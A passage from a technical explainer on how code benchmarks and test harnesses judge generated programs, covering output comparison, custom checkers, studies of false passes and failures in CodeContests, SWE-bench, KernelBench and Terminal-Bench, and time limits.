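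The harness still fails some correct programs. It is case-sensitive, so `Yes` fails against `YES`, and a printed prompt causes a failure because it adds tokens that the expected set doesn't contain. Rounding can also separate nearly equal numbers, such as `0.1234999`, which rounds to 0.123, and `0.1235001`, which rounds to 0.124. The tolerance check accepts such a pair before rounding if each number is on its own line, but it can't parse a line with two numbers, so that output fails.

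For problems in which the model writes a function, the APPS harness compares the returned value with the stored one using Python's ordinary equality, with no tolerance. A function that computes `0.1 + 0.2` returns 0.30000000000000004 and fails if the stored answer is 0.3. The harness also accepts a value that equals the first element of a stored list, apparently because some stored answers are wrapped in an extra list. If a stored answer is the plain list `[3, 7, 9]`, a function that returns only `3` passes.

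Jain and colleagues adapted this code for LiveCodeBench, fixing some cases that the original checker didn't handle and simplifying it to suit their own problems. Their version requires an exact match, so it no longer passes a shuffled list or a reversed set of yes-or-no answers. However, a strict rule is safe only if each test has a single correct answer.

### Custom checkers for problems with many answers

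Some problems have too many valid answers for any stored text to represent. A standard example is topological sorting, or putting jobs in an order that respects their dependencies. The input describes a graph with *n* nodes, one for each job, and a list of edges. An edge from *u* to *v* means job *u* must come before job *v*.

Suppose there are four jobs, where job 1 must come before jobs 2 and 3, and both of these must come before job 4. The valid orders are `1 2 3 4` and `1 3 2 4`. Fewer dependencies allow more valid orders. With no dependencies, all *n*! arrangements of *n* jobs are valid, where *n*! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to *n*. That is 24 for four jobs, 3,628,800 for ten, and about 2.4 billion billion for twenty.

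Storing every valid order is therefore impractical, and the looser comparison rules don't help. An unordered comparison accepts `1 3 2 4`, but it also accepts `4 3 2 1`, which breaks every dependency. APPS accepts any arrangement of the right numbers on one line.

A custom checker for topological sorting can work like this:

```
read n and the list of edges from the test input
order = tokens of the program's output

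if order does not have exactly n tokens: reject
for i from 1 to n:
    job = order[i]
    if job is not a whole number from 1 to n: reject
    if position[job] already has a value: reject
    position[job] = i

for each edge (u, v):
    if position[u] > position[v]: reject
accept
```

For the output `1 3 2 4`, the checker records that job 1 is first, job 3 second, job 2 third and job 4 fourth. Every edge leads from an earlier job to a later one, so the output passes. The output `1 2 4 3` fails at the edge from 3 to 4 because job 4 comes before job 3. The checker's running time grows only with the number of jobs and edges, so it is fast even if the number of valid orders is very large.

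The checks before the last loop are easy to forget. If a checker tests only the edges, it accepts any output for a graph without edges, including empty output.

This checker doesn't use the expected output, but many others need it. If a problem allows circular dependencies, some inputs have no valid order, and the program should print `IMPOSSIBLE` for them. The expected output then shows the checker whether an order exists. If a problem asks for any shortest route, the checker verifies that the route uses real roads and that its total length matches the expected length.

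The expected output may be wrong. If the expected output is `IMPOSSIBLE` and a program prints an order that satisfies every dependency, the program is right and the test is faulty. A good checker reports this as an infrastructure error rather than a wrong output.

Contest organizers usually write their checkers with testlib, a single-file C++ library (`testlib.h`) closely associated with Codeforces. A testlib checker opens three files: the test input, the program's output and the expected output. The library's reading functions validate what they read. If the checker tries to read a whole number from 1 to *n* and the next token in the program's output is missing, is not a number or is out of range, the library rejects the output. This handles several of the checks in the pseudocode above without extra code.

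The checker reports its decision through its exit status. By default, 0 means accepted, 1 means a wrong answer, 2 means badly formatted output and 3 means that the checker or the expected answer is at fault. Testlib includes ready-made checkers for common rules, such as comparing tokens or numbers with a tolerance. Other platforms support the same convention. For example, Yandex's contest platform accepts testlib checkers, and a checker there can also return a number of points.

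### How many problems need a custom checker?

Benchmarks and training sets often reuse old contest problems without the original checkers. Two groups have estimated how many of these problems need more than a text comparison.

In *ScaleBox*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had a language model read the statements of 34,757 Python problems from an open training collection. The model classified 14.57% of them, about 5,060, as unsuitable for exact comparison. About 78% of these allow several valid outputs, and the other 22% need a numeric tolerance. A standard rule with the right tolerance would be enough for the numeric problems, so only about 11% of the collection needs custom checkers.

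The share is higher on Codeforces. Fu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Klear-CodeTest*, put it at about a quarter of the site's problems.

Zheng and colleagues also ran known correct solutions to the flagged problems and found that exact comparison rejected 59.01% of them. The other 41% could have passed because the tests had only one valid answer, even though the problem allows several, or because many programmers choose the same answer by habit, such as always taking the lowest-numbered job first.

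The 59% may include solutions that failed for some other reason, such as a faulty test. A second count in the same paper is better evidence. A different model identified 2,800 problems, out of a filtered set of 26,000, as needing a custom checker. For 1,200 of these (43%), the reference solution failed the exact comparison but passed a checker written for the problem. The two counts cover different selections of problems, but exact comparison rejects a large share of correct solutions in both.

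### Checkers written by language models

Writing thousands of checkers by hand would take too long, so researchers have language models write them. It is hard to tell whether a generated checker is right. Fu and colleagues rely mainly on a model to review each checker, while the other two systems run each checker on outputs with a known verdict.

**Klear-CodeTest** produces custom checkers in two stages. First, a model reads the problem, decides whether it needs a custom checker, and writes one in Python if it does. Then a model reviews the code alongside the problem and corrects any logical errors it finds. Fu and colleagues tried this on 700 problems that need a custom checker, with 100 generated test cases for each. They counted a checker as valid if more than 95% of the test cases passed. The first stage produced valid checkers for 334 problems and the second raised the total to 426,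 which left 39% of the problems without one.

Fu and colleagues report that the second stage mostly added stricter validity checks and more reasonable tolerances, which reduces false passes. Their measure is not well suited to showing fewer false passes, because if the outputs in the test cases are all correct, a checker that accepts everything would also count as valid.

The same project uses its checkers when it creates tests. It runs two known correct solutions on each new input and keeps the input only if their results are consistent. An exact comparison would discard inputs on which the two solutions give different correct answers. For topological sorting, it would tend to keep graphs with only one valid order, which don't need a custom checker.

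*AutoCode* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) has a model write 40 trial cases, each with a valid input, a plausible output that may contain mistakes, the reference solution's output and the verdict the checker should give. The model then writes three checkers, and the system keeps the one whose verdicts most often match those in the trial cases. This is a demanding test because plausible wrong outputs are harder to catch than empty or random ones. But the same model writes both the trial cases and the checkers. If it misreads the problem, for example by overlooking that each job must appear exactly once, both may contain the same mistake, and the test would not reveal it.

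AutoCode also handles interactive problems, in which the program and the judge exchange messages, such as a guessing game in which the judge answers "higher" or "lower". The checker that exchanges these messages with the program is called an interactor. The model first makes small changes to the reference solution, such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to", to produce slightly wrong programs. It then writes three interactors. Of those that accept the original solution, the system picks the one that rejects the most altered programs. This method depends less on the model's reading of the problem, because the original solution is known to be correct. However, a small change doesn't always make a program wrong, so an interactor can be ranked lower for accepting an altered program that still works.

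Zhou and colleagues report that AutoCode's verdicts agree with the official ones for 91.1% of submissions on 7,538 older problems, and for 98.7% on 720 recent Codeforces problems. These figures measure the whole test suite, including the generated inputs, and not just the accuracy of the checkers, so a disagreement may come from a missing test rather than a bad checker. They also include many problems that don't need a custom checker.

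**ScaleBox** begins with the classification described above, which separates problems with several valid outputs from those that need a numeric tolerance. A model then writes a checker that reads the test input, the expected output and the program's output. Before using the checker, the system tests that it accepts the output of correct solutions and rejects empty or known wrong outputs. If the checker fails, the model writes a new one.

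During normal use, ScaleBox tries a simple comparison first and runs the custom checker only if that comparison fails. Zheng and colleagues do this to save time, but it also prevents a faulty checker from rejecting an output that is identical to the expected one. It does not protect against a checker that accepts wrong outputs.

Of the three projects, only ScaleBox reports the accuracy of its checkers on correct and wrong programs separately. Zheng and colleagues took 27 difficult contest problems that already had checkers written by people, along with 269 correct and 260 wrong submissions. They had each of four models write checkers for the problems, with up to 20 attempts per problem, and evaluated the valid ones:

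| Model that wrote the checkers | Correct submissions accepted (true positive rate) | Wrong submissions rejected (true negative rate) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 96.3% | 86.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 96.3% | 88.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 90.0% | 86.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 90.3% | 84.2% |

All four models wrote checkers that reject between 4% and 10% of correct submissions, far fewer than the 43% or 59% that exact comparison rejected in the larger collections. But the checkers also accept between 11.5% and 15.8% of wrong submissions. Exact comparison would accept almost none of these, because a wrong output can't match a correct one.

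Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how many of the programs are correct. If 500 of 1,000 programs are correct, the checkers from Claude 3.7 Sonnet would accept about 480 of them, along with about 60 wrong ones. If only 100 are correct, the checkers would accept about 96 of them and just over 100 wrong ones, so most of the accepted programs would be wrong.

The sample is small. A true positive rate of 96.3% means that about ten of the 269 correct submissions were rejected. There were about ten correct submissions per problem, and those for the same problem all depend on the same kind of checker, so one bad checker could cause all of the errors. The models tested are also no longer the strongest available, so newer ones may do better.

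### Leaving out problems with several answers

A benchmark can avoid custom checkers by excluding every problem that needs one. Yang, Kuang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* for TestCase-Eval, a set of 500 Codeforces problems from 2024 used to measure how well models write test inputs that expose wrong programs. They excluded problems that need a custom checker because multiple valid outputs often make the verdicts unreliable. They then ran ten correct human solutions to each remaining problem and kept the problem only if all ten printed identical outputs.

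Running several solutions believed to be correct is an easy check for any benchmark. If two of them print different outputs, either the comparison is too strict or one of the solutions is wrong, and a person can find out which. But ten solutions can agree even when other answers are valid, because programmers who follow the same textbook method will often print the same one.

Excluding problems with several valid answers makes verdicts more reliable but changes what the benchmark measures. Fu and colleagues estimate that a quarter of Codeforces problems are of this kind, so the exclusion would remove a large group. The remaining problems mostly require a single result, such as a count, a minimum or a yes or no, while the excluded ones more often require the program to construct something, such as a schedule, a route or an arrangement. A model may be better at one kind than the other, so a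 score on the remaining problems is weak evidence about the excluded ones. A short single answer is also easier to get right by luck than a valid schedule for twenty jobs with many dependencies.

Another option is to keep such a problem but reword it so that only one answer is correct. For topological sorting, the statement can require the order that puts the lowest-numbered available job first at every step. An exact comparison then works without a custom checker. But the task becomes harder, because an ordinary topological sort no longer solves it. The program must track which jobs are available and always pick the lowest-numbered one.

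## How often do the tests themselves give the wrong verdict?

Even if the output comparison is perfect, a program with a bug will pass when no test input triggers the bug, and a faulty test can fail a correct program.

The neighbour-counting program from the distinct-values task gives the right count for every sorted list, so no number of sorted tests would reveal its mistake. The unsorted list `3 7 3` does reveal it, because the program prints `3` instead of `2`.

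### How many random tests does it take to find a bug?

Suppose a bug affects a share *q* of random inputs. One random test misses it with probability 1 − *q*, so *n* independent tests all miss it with probability

$$(1-q)^n$$

| Share of inputs that trigger the bug | 10 tests miss it | 100 tests miss it | 1,000 tests miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 0.003% | practically never |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
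| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

A harness needs about 300 random tests to have a 95% chance of catching a bug that affects 1% of inputs. The number grows in proportion as bugs get rarer, to about 3,000 tests for a bug that affects 0.1% of inputs.

The share *q* depends on how the inputs are drawn. The neighbour-counting program fails when a number appears twice with a different one in between, which happens in about 6% of random lists of five numbers between 1 and 100. Ten such lists miss the bug 55% of the time. If the numbers range up to a billion, repeats almost never occur in lists this short, and even thousands of tests will probably miss the bug. But a single list of 100,000 numbers in that range contains a suitable repeat 99% of the time.

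The formula also assumes that each test has an independent chance of finding the bug. If the program that generates the lists also sorts them, *q* is zero and no number of tests will find the bug.

### Rare structures and slow algorithms

Some inputs are so unusual that random generation practically never produces them. Suppose a task asks whether a string of 20 letters reads the same backwards. Only about one random string in 141 trillion does, so practically every random test has the answer `NO`, and a program that always prints `NO` passes. To test this task properly, somebody has to construct strings whose answer is `YES`.

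Slow algorithms cause a similar problem. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding up the distances from all nodes in a tree to its root, where every node except the root is attached to one parent. A simple program walks from each node to the root separately. In a random tree with 100,000 nodes, the average walk takes about 11 steps, for a total of roughly a million. If the nodes form a single chain, the average walk takes 50,000 steps and the total is 5 billion. A better program gets each node's distance by adding one edge to its parent's distance, which takes about 100,000 steps for either tree.

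Random trees therefore don't distinguish the two programs, and a test needs a large chain to do so. Such tests matter more for generated code than for human code. He et al. found that excessive running time accounted for 30.0% of the wrong programs from three language models, but only 14.9% of those from people.

### Tests that reject correct programs

A contest problem comes with guarantees about its input, such as the largest possible number or that a list is sorted. A correct program may rely on these guarantees. For example, it can search a sorted list for a number by looking at the middle, discarding the half that can't contain the number, and repeating. If a test supplies an unsorted list, this method may miss a number that is there. A reference solution that reads the whole list would still find it, and the correct program would then fail the test.

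An invalid input can also make the expected output meaningless. A test for a topological sorting problem might include circular dependencies even though the problem rules them out. No valid order exists for that input, so the expected output is whatever the reference solution happened to print.

Tests can also require something that isn't in the problem statement, such as a particular function name. This is rare in tests for contest problems but common in tests taken from software projects.

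A program must usually pass every test, so one faulty test can cause all correct programs to fail. If 1% of tests are faulty and the faults occur independently, a suite of 100 tests has a 63% chance of containing at least one faulty test. Adding tests can therefore increase false failures, even though it reduces false passes.

### Early measurements

In their 2022 paper on AlphaCode, Li and colleagues estimated false passes by reading one passing program for each of 50 problems per dataset. On APPS, 60% of these programs were wrong. With so small a sample, the true share could easily be 14 percentage points higher or lower.

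The share of passing programs that were wrong was similar, at 62%, for CodeContests, Li and colleagues' own collection of contest problems. They then added tests by mutation, which makes small random changes to existing inputs, such as increasing a number or swapping two characters. They kept a changed input only if 30 correct solutions gave the same output for it. The extra tests reduced the share to 4%, but 46% of passing programs were still either wrong or too slow, because small changes to small inputs don't produce the large inputs that expose slow programs.

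In 2023, *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* introduced EvalPlus, which added tests to HumanEval. A language model wrote some initial inputs, mutation produced many more, and a reference solution supplied the expected outputs. The added tests lowered models' pass@k scores by up to 28.9%. The paper also reported defects in 18 of HumanEval's 164 reference solutions.

### CodeContests+

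Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CodeContests+*, examined the CodeContests tests on a much larger scale and wrote replacements. Most contest sites keep their tests secret, so anyone who wants to train a model on these problems has to create new ones. The method has four steps:

1. One model reads the problem, lists the constraints and likely mistakes, and writes a **generator**, a program that produces test inputs. The model also supplies about 20 commands that tell the generator which sizes and special cases to produce.
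2. Another model writes a **validator**, a program that checks whether an input meets all the constraints. The validator must accept the sample inputs in the problem statement.
3. The system runs the validator on every generated input. If an input breaks a constraint, the first model receives the error message and revises its generator.
4. A known correct solution produces the expected outputs. Each problem also gets a checker.

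A generator can produce inputs too large for any model to write out directly in one reply. For example, a short program can produce a graph with a million nodes in a moment.

Wang and colleagues ran their validators on the 1.18 million generated tests in the original CodeContests and found that only 0.79 million, or 67.1%, met the constraints. This figure is uncertain because models wrote the validators, which may accept invalid tests if they overlook a constraint or reject valid ones if they have a bug. The new tests all pass the validators, but only because the system discards any that fail.

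They then tested both collections on real contest submissions, treating the contest sites' verdicts as the truth. For each problem, they sampled up to 100 correct and 100 wrong programs, and kept the 10,166 problems with at least ten of each. This left 1.72 million submissions, and testing them took more than 300 million program runs.

For over 4,000 problems in the original CodeContests, the tests accepted at most 10% of correct programs (the true positive rate) and rejected at least 90% of incorrect ones (the true negative rate). A high true negative rate means little by itself, since a harness that rejects every program scores 100%. Wang and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to invalid tests and missing custom checkers.

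The CodeContests+ paper calls a problem's tests accurate if both rates are at least 90%. The largest version of CodeContests+, with 98 tests per problem, has almost twice as many problems with accurate tests as the original CodeContests, which has 101 tests per problem. A smaller version with only 25 tests per problem still has over 80% more than the original, so the quality of the tests evidently mattered more than their number.

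To see whether this helps training, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B by reinforcement learning with each collection. A program earned +1 if it passed all tests and −1 otherwise. They then evaluated both models on LiveCodeBench, averaging 15 attempts per problem:

| LiveCodeBench problems | Trained with original tests | Trained with CodeContests+ |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95.8% | 96.5% |
| Medium | 78.6% | 81.2% |
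| Hard | 32.9% | 34.0% |

The gains are small but in the same direction, and they may not come from better tests alone. The paper says the two training sets have the same problems, but it also describes the new one as a subset with both rates above 90%. If the original set kept its unsolvable problems, part of the gain comes from removing them.

### HardTests

HardTests (He et al.) is a collection of 26,600 problems with tests designed to expose specific mistakes. For each problem, GPT-4o writes ten small inputs directly and then writes programs that generate larger ones. If the answers fall into categories, such as `YES` and `NO`, it writes a separate generator for each category. It also describes several flawed solutions, such as one that tries every possibility, and writes generators for inputs on which they should fail or run too slowly.

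A validator removes invalid inputs. Up to eight human solutions then compute the outputs, which the system uses only if two solutions agree on more than 90% of the inputs. The model calls cost about $0.23 per problem.

To evaluate the tests, He and colleagues used three models to write ten programs each for 1,253 problems from Codeforces and AtCoder. They checked whether each program was correct by submitting it to Codeforces or running AtCoder's official tests. The table compares HardTests with CodeContests and TACO, another training collection, whose tests come directly from a language model. Each figure is an average over four difficulty levels.

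| Tests | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B: passing programs that are correct | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B: true positive rate | GPT-4o: passing programs that are correct | GPT-4o: true positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TACO | 61% | 79% | 88% | 75% |
| CodeContests | 52% | 86% | 85% | 89% |
| HardTests, directly written inputs only | 42% | 92% | 81% | 98% |
| HardTests, complete | 79% | 92% | 93% | 96% |

In the third row, most of the 7B model's programs that passed the ten small inputs were wrong. Adding the generated inputs nearly doubled the share of passing programs that were correct, and rejected hardly any additional correct programs.

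The same tests look worse for the weaker model because fewer of its programs are correct. On the hardest problems, 56% of its programs that passed HardTests were correct, compared with 18% for TACO. HardTests had a smaller advantage on human submissions to 800 Codeforces problems, where 79% of the programs that passed it were correct, compared with 81% for TACO, but it accepted many more of the correct programs.

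He and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B on about 5,000 problems, using either TACO's tests or their own, HardTests. The model's pass@1 was 38.5% before training, 37.0% after training with TACO and 39.4% after training with HardTests. The evaluation had only 105 problems, so the gap between the two trained models is two or three problems. The difference in pass@10 was clearer, at 57.1% with TACO and 64.8% with HardTests.

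### CodeContests-O

Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) improve tests in *CodeContests-O* by running them on submissions already known to be correct or wrong. GPT-5 writes a test generator and a checker. The system runs the resulting tests and reports false passes, false failures and crashes to GPT-5, which revises the generator. The process stops after three rounds, or earlier if the tests accept 95% of correct programs and reject 90% of wrong ones.

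The published version reports a true positive rate of 89.35% and a true negative rate of 90.30%, measured on about 11 million submissions. An earlier preprint gives the same rates for the second round and slightly higher ones for the third. It also compares the older collections:

| Tests | True positive rate | True negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 85.2% | 81.5% |
| CodeContests+, 25 tests per problem | 85.7% | 86.0% |
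| CodeContests+, 97 tests per problem | 83.8% | 89.4% |
| HardTests | 68.1% | 89.2% |
| CodeContests-O, before feedback | 86.0% | 89.4% |
| CodeContests-O, after three rounds | 89.4% | 90.9% |

The two CodeContests+ rows show the trade-off from adding tests. The larger suite rejects more wrong programs but also slightly more correct ones.

The improvement from feedback may be somewhat exaggerated because Cai and colleagues evaluate the tests on the same pool of submissions that guided the revisions. New programs would contain mistakes the model hadn't seen. However, the tests were already competitive before any feedback. The finished collection has about 40 tests per problem.

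Qwen2.5-7B scored 25.1% on LiveCodeBench before reinforcement learning, 27.1% after training with the original CodeContests and 34.6% after training with CodeContests-O. The gain from CodeContests-O is much larger than the one from CodeContests+ on the 32B model, but the models, training methods and evaluation problems differ.

### Why the papers disagree

The three papers give incompatible figures for the same tests. If the original CodeContests rejects at least 90% of correct programs on over 4,000 of its 10,166 problems, its average true positive rate can't exceed about 65%. But Cai and colleagues measured 85%, and He and colleagues 86% to 90%. Li and colleagues kept a mutated input only if 30 correct solutions agreed on its output, which fits the higher figures better.

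Part of the difference may come from the choice of programs. Cai et al. removed any "correct" program that failed a sample test in their environment, which would raise the true positive rate. He et al. used fewer problems and had to recreate the CodeContests method for the AtCoder problems. The rule for comparing outputs could also matter, since a missing custom checker can make nearly every correct program fail.

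The gap is even larger for HardTests. HardTests reports true positive rates of 92% to 96%, but Cai and colleagues found only 68%. They suggest that its emphasis on extreme cases filters out valid solutions. That probably doesn't fully explain the 68%, because a valid extreme input with the right expected output can fail a correct program only if the comparison is too strict or the program runs out of time or memory. A true positive rate depends on the whole set-up, including the comparison rule and the machine, so figures from different papers are hard to compare.

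The labels can also be wrong, because all three papers treat the contest site's verdict as the truth. Official tests miss bugs too, as successful hacks on Codeforces show. *Arbiter*, a system described in *Beyond the Verdict* (2026), found counterexamples for two programs that had full marks on the official tests of the USA Computing Olympiad. One contained a needless loop that took *c*² steps for a group of *c* equal items, so a large group made it exceed the time limit. The other used a number that could occur in the data to mean "no value yet", and a 14-byte input made it print a wrong answer.

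Such errors can make a good test suite score too low. If a new suite correctly rejects a program that the contest site wrongly accepted, the study records a false failure, and the suite's true positive rate falls.

### False passes in SWE-bench

Tasks from real software projects usually have no official verdict on each generated program. SWE-bench instead relies on tests that developers wrote for their own fix. According to *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025), the benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed with that fix. A model's patch can therefore break something else in the project and still pass.

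The mathematics library SymPy, for example, crashed when users created a point in a certain mode. A model's patch stopped the crash but also let users create a point with an imaginary coordinate. The developers' patch correctly reports an error for such a point. The benchmark's tests didn't cover this case, so the wrong patch passed. In the study, a generated test that gives different results for the two patches revealed the difference.

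This method treats the developers' fix as the standard, but a patch that gives a different result isn't always wrong. If the issue doesn't specify some behaviour, two correct patches may handle it differently, and a person has to decide whether the difference matters.

Yu and colleagues added tests to SWE-bench and found, according to Zhu and colleagues, that at least one wrong patch had passed the original tests on 7.7% of tasks in SWE-bench Lite (about 23) and 5.2% in SWE-bench Verified (about 26). These are shares of tasks rather than patches, so they are not false pass rates. The true shares could be higher, because the added tests may have missed other wrong patches.

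According to *SWE-ABS* (2026), the tests are weak because some never run the code that a patch affects, and others run it but don't check the result closely enough. To cover the missed code, the system traces which code depends on the patch and writes tests for it. To make the checks stricter, it creates plausible but wrong patches that pass the existing tests, then writes tests that reject them. It also tries to avoid tests that depend on incidental details of the developers' fix, since such tests would reject other correct patches.

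### OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro

Tests written for one particular fix can also be too strict. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove such problems. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, and OpenAI kept 500. Many faults remained after this review, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

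The new audit covered 138 tasks that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks:

| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require particular implementation details | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check functions that the description doesn't mention | 18.8% | 26 |
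| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

In one task, a model had to make the code-analysis tool Pylint show Python type hints in its diagrams. The developers had added a function, `get_annotation`, and their tests import it by name. The task description doesn't include that name, so a correct patch that organizes the code differently fails before the tests start. In another task, the original SymPy change fixed three issues, but the description covers only one. Models often fixed that issue and then failed the tests for the other two.

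The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that o3 often failed. The 82 faulty tasks are about 16% of the 500, but the true share could be higher because the audit did not include the other 362. Choosing tasks that a model failed is also a poor way to find tests that are too weak, because weak tests let models pass.

Unreasonably strict tests also favor models that have seen the project's later code over equally capable models that haven't. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its researchers had considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning included the information that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

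OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. It later withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated these tasks and a researcher made the final decisions, identifying 200 as broken. Five engineers also independently reviewed each flagged task and identified 249 as broken.

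This audit also looked for tests that let incomplete solutions pass. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, while the figure from the agent-assisted review was 4.1%. Both reviews covered the same flagged tasks, so the difference shows how much the result depends on human judgment. Neither review examined the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so both percentages may be too low.

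### Weak random inputs in KernelBench

In KernelBench, models write kernels, small programs that run many calculations at once on a graphics processor. The harness runs each kernel and a reference implementation on the same random arrays of numbers and compares the results. It changes the numbers from test to test, but not the arrays' shape or layout in memory.

A kernel can therefore contain a serious bug that the tests never trigger. In one example from Zhu and colleagues, the benchmark accepted a kernel that divides a sum among many parallel workers. If there are more workers than numbers to add, the kernel can read memory that it never filled with data.

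Random inputs can also fail to expose errors. The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. If all the random inputs are negative, a kernel that always returns zero passes every test, no matter how many the harness runs.

Zhu and colleagues measured the effect by asking the model o3-mini to look for flaws in three generated kernels per task and write tests that expose them. They checked these tests by hand and ran them on a larger set of kernels from an earlier project. The share of those kernels previously judged correct had been about 31 percentage points too high.

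This result depends on what counts as correct. A kernel that works for only one array shape is wrong if the task requires a general function, but it may be acceptable if the task specifies that shape. The added tests covered only one of KernelBench's levels, so the 31 points apply only to that level.

### The Terminal-Bench 2.0 audit

Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks in which an AI agent works through a computer's command line. Its creators had people and language models review the tasks before release, and also tried to cheat the tests. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, nevertheless found defects in 28 tasks, or 31%. Some tasks had more than one kind:

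| Defect | Tasks affected |
|---|---|
| The instructions and the tests disagree | 16 |
| Something outside the task changed after release, such as a software package or website | 12 |
| The environment or its limits prevent a valid solution from running reliably | 8 |

In one task, an agent had to make a database query faster. The tests required the database file to stay identical byte for byte, but the instructions didn't say so. An agent that changed the file while following the instructions would have failed unfairly. The repair added the requirement to the instructions and kept the test.

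Buchanan and colleagues combined reports from users, records of earlier attempts and reviews by AI agents. They also reran each task's reference solution, because if a solution known to work no longer passes, something in the task or its environment must have changed. The benchmark's maintainers then decided which repairs to accept.

AI reviewers alone would not have been enough. The automated process flagged 20 of the 28 defective tasks that the maintainers eventually repaired, along with 15 that they did not repair. This comparison favours the process, because it had helped to identify the defects.

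The scores of 19 agents changed by up to 12 percentage points on the repaired benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.1. On five tasks, the pass rate rose from at most 15% to over 50%, mostly because the old tests had rejected valid solutions. Other old tests had accepted invalid solutions, and making them stricter lowered the pass rate.

A separate trial gives a better idea of what this kind of audit misses, because people reviewed every task. Buchanan and colleagues applied the process to 34 tasks from Harbor-Index, a collection drawn from 29 benchmarks. The process flagged 14 tasks, and the reviewers confirmed defects in 12 of them. They also found defects the process had missed, including an incorrect reference answer, a test whose verdict could change from run to run, and a question with two plausible answers.

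## Why does every run need a time limit, and when does the limit give the wrong verdict?

A harness has to limit how long it waits for each program because some generated programs never finish. A loop runs forever if the code never increases its counter. Two threads (parts of a program that run at the same time) can deadlock, each waiting for the other. A program can also wait for input that never comes. In the distinct-values task, a model might write code that reads two lines, although each test supplies only one. The program then waits forever if the harness leaves the input stream open after sending the test. If the harness closes the stream, Python raises an error and the program crashes at once.

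Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify such programs in advance. Suppose a function `halts` could always tell whether a program stops. Somebody could write a program that calls `halts` on its own code, loops forever if the result is "yes" and stops if the result is "no". Either result would be wrong, so `halts` cannot exist.

Such a function wouldn't help much anyway, because many programs eventually stop but take far too long. A program that orders 20 jobs by trying every arrangement could run for 77,000 years at a million arrangements per second.

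### One limit with two purposes

A time limit protects the harness from programs that hang, and it rejects algorithms that are too slow. A single limit often has to serve both purposes, although they call for different values.

To protect the harness, the limit only has to be short enough that hung programs don't hold up the others. If 500 of 10,000 runs hang, they waste 83 minutes of one worker's time with a 10-second limit and more than eight hours with a 60-second limit. A time limit also restrains programs that use more memory the longer they run. *A polynomial-time algorithm for recognizing high-bandwidth graphs* (2026) describes experiments in which one memory-intensive algorithm led to memory errors and system freezes with a limit of 120 seconds, but not with a limit of 90 seconds.

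Rejecting slow algorithms takes more care. The limit must fall between the running times of acceptable and unacceptable programs, and the tests must include inputs large enough to separate the two. On the chain of 100,000 nodes described earlier, the good program takes about 100,000 steps and the simple one 5 billion. At ten million steps per second, a plausible speed for Python, the good program finishes in a hundredth of a second and the simple one takes more than eight minutes. Any limit between one second and five minutes gives the right verdict on both. The exact limit matters only when acceptable and unacceptable programs have similar running times.

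A harness can also use two limits, one for the verdict and a later one for killing the program. According to *Reproduction Report for SV-COMP 2023* (2023), a result in SV-COMP, a competition for software verification tools, earns no points if it arrives after 900 seconds, but the system doesn't kill the tool until about 960 seconds. A harness for contest problems could set 2 seconds for the verdict and 10 seconds for the kill. It would then have the actual running time of every program that finished in between, and could count those that narrowly missed the limit.

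A single limit doesn't suit every problem either. In *s2n-bignum-bench* (2026), models write proofs about low-level code, and some valid proofs take a long time to check. A low limit would reject these proofs, while a high one would let failed attempts run for hours. The benchmark therefore has a default limit for each category and separate limits for individual problems. The right limit also depends on the programming language or tool. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) allows 30 seconds for the verification tool Dafny but 90 seconds for another tool, Nagini, because Nagini must first translate the program and start a Java system.

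### What a timeout proves

A timeout shows only that the program did not finish within the limit. Given more time, it might have printed the right answer, printed a wrong one, run out of memory or continued forever.

Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, measured how often each of these happens. They had models write programs for hard LiveCodeBench problems and reran the programs that had exceeded a time or memory limit, with 100 times as much time. Depending on how they had trained the model, between 16% and 40% then passed every test. In one group of 153 programs, the results were:

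| Result with 100 times the time | Share of programs |
|---|---|
| Passed every test | 37% |
| Printed a wrong answer | 3% |
| Ran out of memory | 9% |
| Still did not finish | 47% |

Many of these programs were therefore correct but slow. The largest group still had no verdict, so Zheng and colleagues had a language model judge whether its code was logically correct. People reviewed the cases where the model's votes disagreed. Across both stages, they reclassified 5% to 32% of the original failures as wrong rather than slow.

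Whether a correct but slow program should fail depends on the task. When a contest problem states a limit of 2 seconds, speed is part of the task, so a timeout is a fair failure if the harness measured the time properly. If the task sets no speed requirement, the same timeout may be a false failure. A harness should at least record timeouts separately from wrong outputs. This also helps when a model gets its program back for repair, since it would have to find a faster method after a timeout and a logical error after a wrong output.

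### Stopping a program from outside

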